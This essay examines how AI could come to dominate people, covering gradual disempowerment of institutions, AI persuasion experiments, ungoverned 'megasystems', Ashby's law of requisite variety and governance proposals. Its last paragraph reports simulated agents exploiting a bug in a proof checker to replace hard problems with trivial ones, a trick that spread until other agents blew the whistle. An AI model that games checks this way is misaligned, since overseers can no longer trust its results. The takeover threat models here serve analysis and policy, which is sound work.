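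Heylighen has long expected people and machines to grow intelligent together. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), he argued that superhuman intelligence would be spread across all people and artefacts on the internet, with no single AI at its centre. A version of that paper became a chapter of *The End of the Beginning*, a collection edited by Ben and Ted Goertzel. The next chapter, also about the global brain, is by his Brussels colleague Clément Vidal and is followed by a printed exchange, *Dialogue 11.1* (2015). In it, someone, probably Ben Goertzel, praises the case for a benevolent global brain as plausible but doubts that it is particularly likely, since individual AGI systems might become superintelligent and dominant first. The criticism seems to be directed at Vidal, but it also applies to Heylighen. Even if cooperation between people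 and AI would eventually produce the greater intelligence, a single AI could prevent this by becoming dominant sooner.

### Institutions stop needing people

AI may be able to dominate human collectives without ruling them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people.

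Suppose a government spends 10 on schools, and educated workers later pay 15 more in tax. Even a minister who doesn't care about children will keep the schools open. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work people used to do, the schools bring in only 1.5 in extra tax, and the government loses 8.5 by running them. They will then stay open only if voters insist or somebody in power values them for other reasons.

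For this to become domination, AI must first be cheap and good enough to replace most people. Competition must then push institutions to use it, even where their leaders would prefer not to. Genewein and colleagues describe this pressure on states, which may lose influence if they refuse a powerful technology that others adopt. The institutions must then drift away from what people want. Finally, people must lose the means to correct them, perhaps because wealth that no longer comes from wages pays for lobbying, news and police. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce each other.

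Critics dispute different parts of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt advanced AI, and many jobs to become supervising it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted rapid progress but doubted that people would lose control if each AI did what its owner wanted at little extra cost. A shareholder could ask her AI whether the company was acting against her interests, and a voter could ask whether a law was against hers.

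Greenblatt's reply is strong for people who own something. But an AI that serves its owner perfectly may still harm everyone who owns nothing, and a voter's adviser is of little use if the government ignores votes. The last link is therefore the weakest, because people who lose their usefulness don't automatically lose their power. Norway has remained a healthy democracy despite its large oil income, whereas several other oil states have not. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that what a country has in place beforehand matters a great deal. But Norway still needs its people to run the ministries, the hospitals and the army, so it is only a mild version of the problem.

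### Persuading people to go along

An AI that could persuade people wouldn't need to defeat them, and persuasion could strengthen the other routes. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Adapting the arguments to the individual made less difference. The models persuaded people largely by giving them many factual claims, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

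*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than debating champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which is better evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion on a questionnaire.

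Ruling by persuasion would still be difficult. Outside an experiment, people can end the conversation, and they also hear from rival persuaders. If two parties use equally persuasive AIs, much of the effect may cancel out. The danger is greater when one company provides the adviser that people consult about everything.

Schneider has a similar worry, that people may come to trust a chatbot as a friend, hand over private details and let their own judgement weaken, while its owner uses what social media companies have learned about holding attention. She compares them to a frog in slowly heating water. Nobody has shown that the whole sequence is happening, but most of its parts exist, and people might not notice the change because each day would be much like the one before.

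### A system nobody governs

Schneider uses the term *AI megasystem* for a large system of interconnected AI services, owned by one company or several. She and Kyle Kilian described the "megasystem control problem" in 2023. Each developer can test its own model, but the services of rival firms may together behave in ways that no developer foresaw. Schneider compares testing them separately to studying one bird in order to explain a flock. No company or government has the authority to control the whole system, and it may be hard even to identify which services belong to it.

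Two booksellers gave a harmless demonstration in 2011. According to the biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed it, one seller's program set the price of a textbook about flies at 0.9983 times its competitor's price. The other program charged about 1.2706 times the first one's. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At this rate, a $100 book passes $1 million after 39 rounds. The price reached about $23.7 million before someone intervened. Either rule would have been reasonable without the other program.

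Something similar could give AI control over people only if several things happened. Firms would have to connect their services until each depended on the others, as they might in a patchwork AGI. The services would then have to produce harmful joint behaviour that nobody had planned. This behaviour would have to continue despite attempts to correct it, and everyone would have to be unable or unwilling to switch off enough services to end it.

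Joint behaviour that nobody planned is common, so the main doubt is whether it would last. The booksellers' prices collapsed once someone looked at them. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive American share prices sharply down within minutes, but an automatic rule stopped trading in the main futures market for five seconds and the fall there ended. A megasystem would be far more dangerous if it repaired itself or if hospitals and power stations couldn't work without it. In the second case, it could dominate people without having any aims, because turning it off would do more damage than leaving it on.

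Schneider's example is a game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's agents learned to take boxes and ramps to help their team. It shows that training can produce tactics that developers didn't expect. But the agents were competing as their rewards encouraged them to, so the example gives little reason to think that services from rival companies would cooperate. The agents in the Hugging Face incident are better evidence of unplanned cooperation, although they all came from one company.

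### How much variety does a governor need?

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby stated a limit on control in the 1950s that people often apply to governments and complex technology. His *law of requisite variety* concerns a regulator who chooses a response to each disturbance. If no single response makes two different disturbances turn out the same, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

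Suppose a power grid may be short by anywhere from 0 to 5 whole units, and an operator can add 0, 2 or 4. She can always reduce the shortage to 0 or 1, so six disturbances and three responses lead to two outcomes. No set of three responses could guarantee a single outcome. To remove the shortage every time, she needs six responses.

The law implies that an agency which can only approve or ban AI systems will govern them crudely. If a thousand kinds of failure each need a different remedy, an agency with two responses can reduce the number of possible outcomes to no fewer than 500. More staff, better instruments and AI assistants could give it more responses. But even with enough responses, the agency may choose the wrong one or act too late.

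The law does not imply that a governor must be as intelligent as whatever it governs. People may not care about most of the differences between outcomes. A governor can also reduce the number of disturbances. For example, an agent that cannot reach the internet has fewer ways to cause trouble. An off switch breaks the law's assumption because it makes many disturbances lead to the same outcome. The operator could get a single outcome every time by disconnecting the town, but this would leave the town without power.

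This suggests keeping AI systems separable, so that people can switch one off without too much disruption. A hospital might regularly practise working without its AI, and a bank might be required to have a way to change suppliers within a week. Automatic pauses would help where services react to each other faster than people can follow. Shared accident reports would help investigators find problems that no single company can see.

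Other proposals apply to developers. Genewein and colleagues mention licences for systems that use more than a certain amount of computing power, compulsory tests before release, and deliberate slowdowns. These would mostly slow a race towards a single dominant system and give others time to respond. They might do less about gradual disempowerment, because an AI that passes every test can still replace the workers a government used to depend on. To address that, people would need rights that don't depend on their usefulness, such as a public share in AI profits, protected voting rights and offices that only people may hold. All of these proposals are harder to carry out internationally, since a country that slows down, or keeps people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply, may fear losing to one that doesn't.

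AI agents could also help watch each other. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the program that checked the proofs, which let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the other agents pointed out the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers, and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers think these whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call for help. Agents given these powers would need protection against persuasion and collusion, and it would probably be unwise to use copies of the agents they watch.
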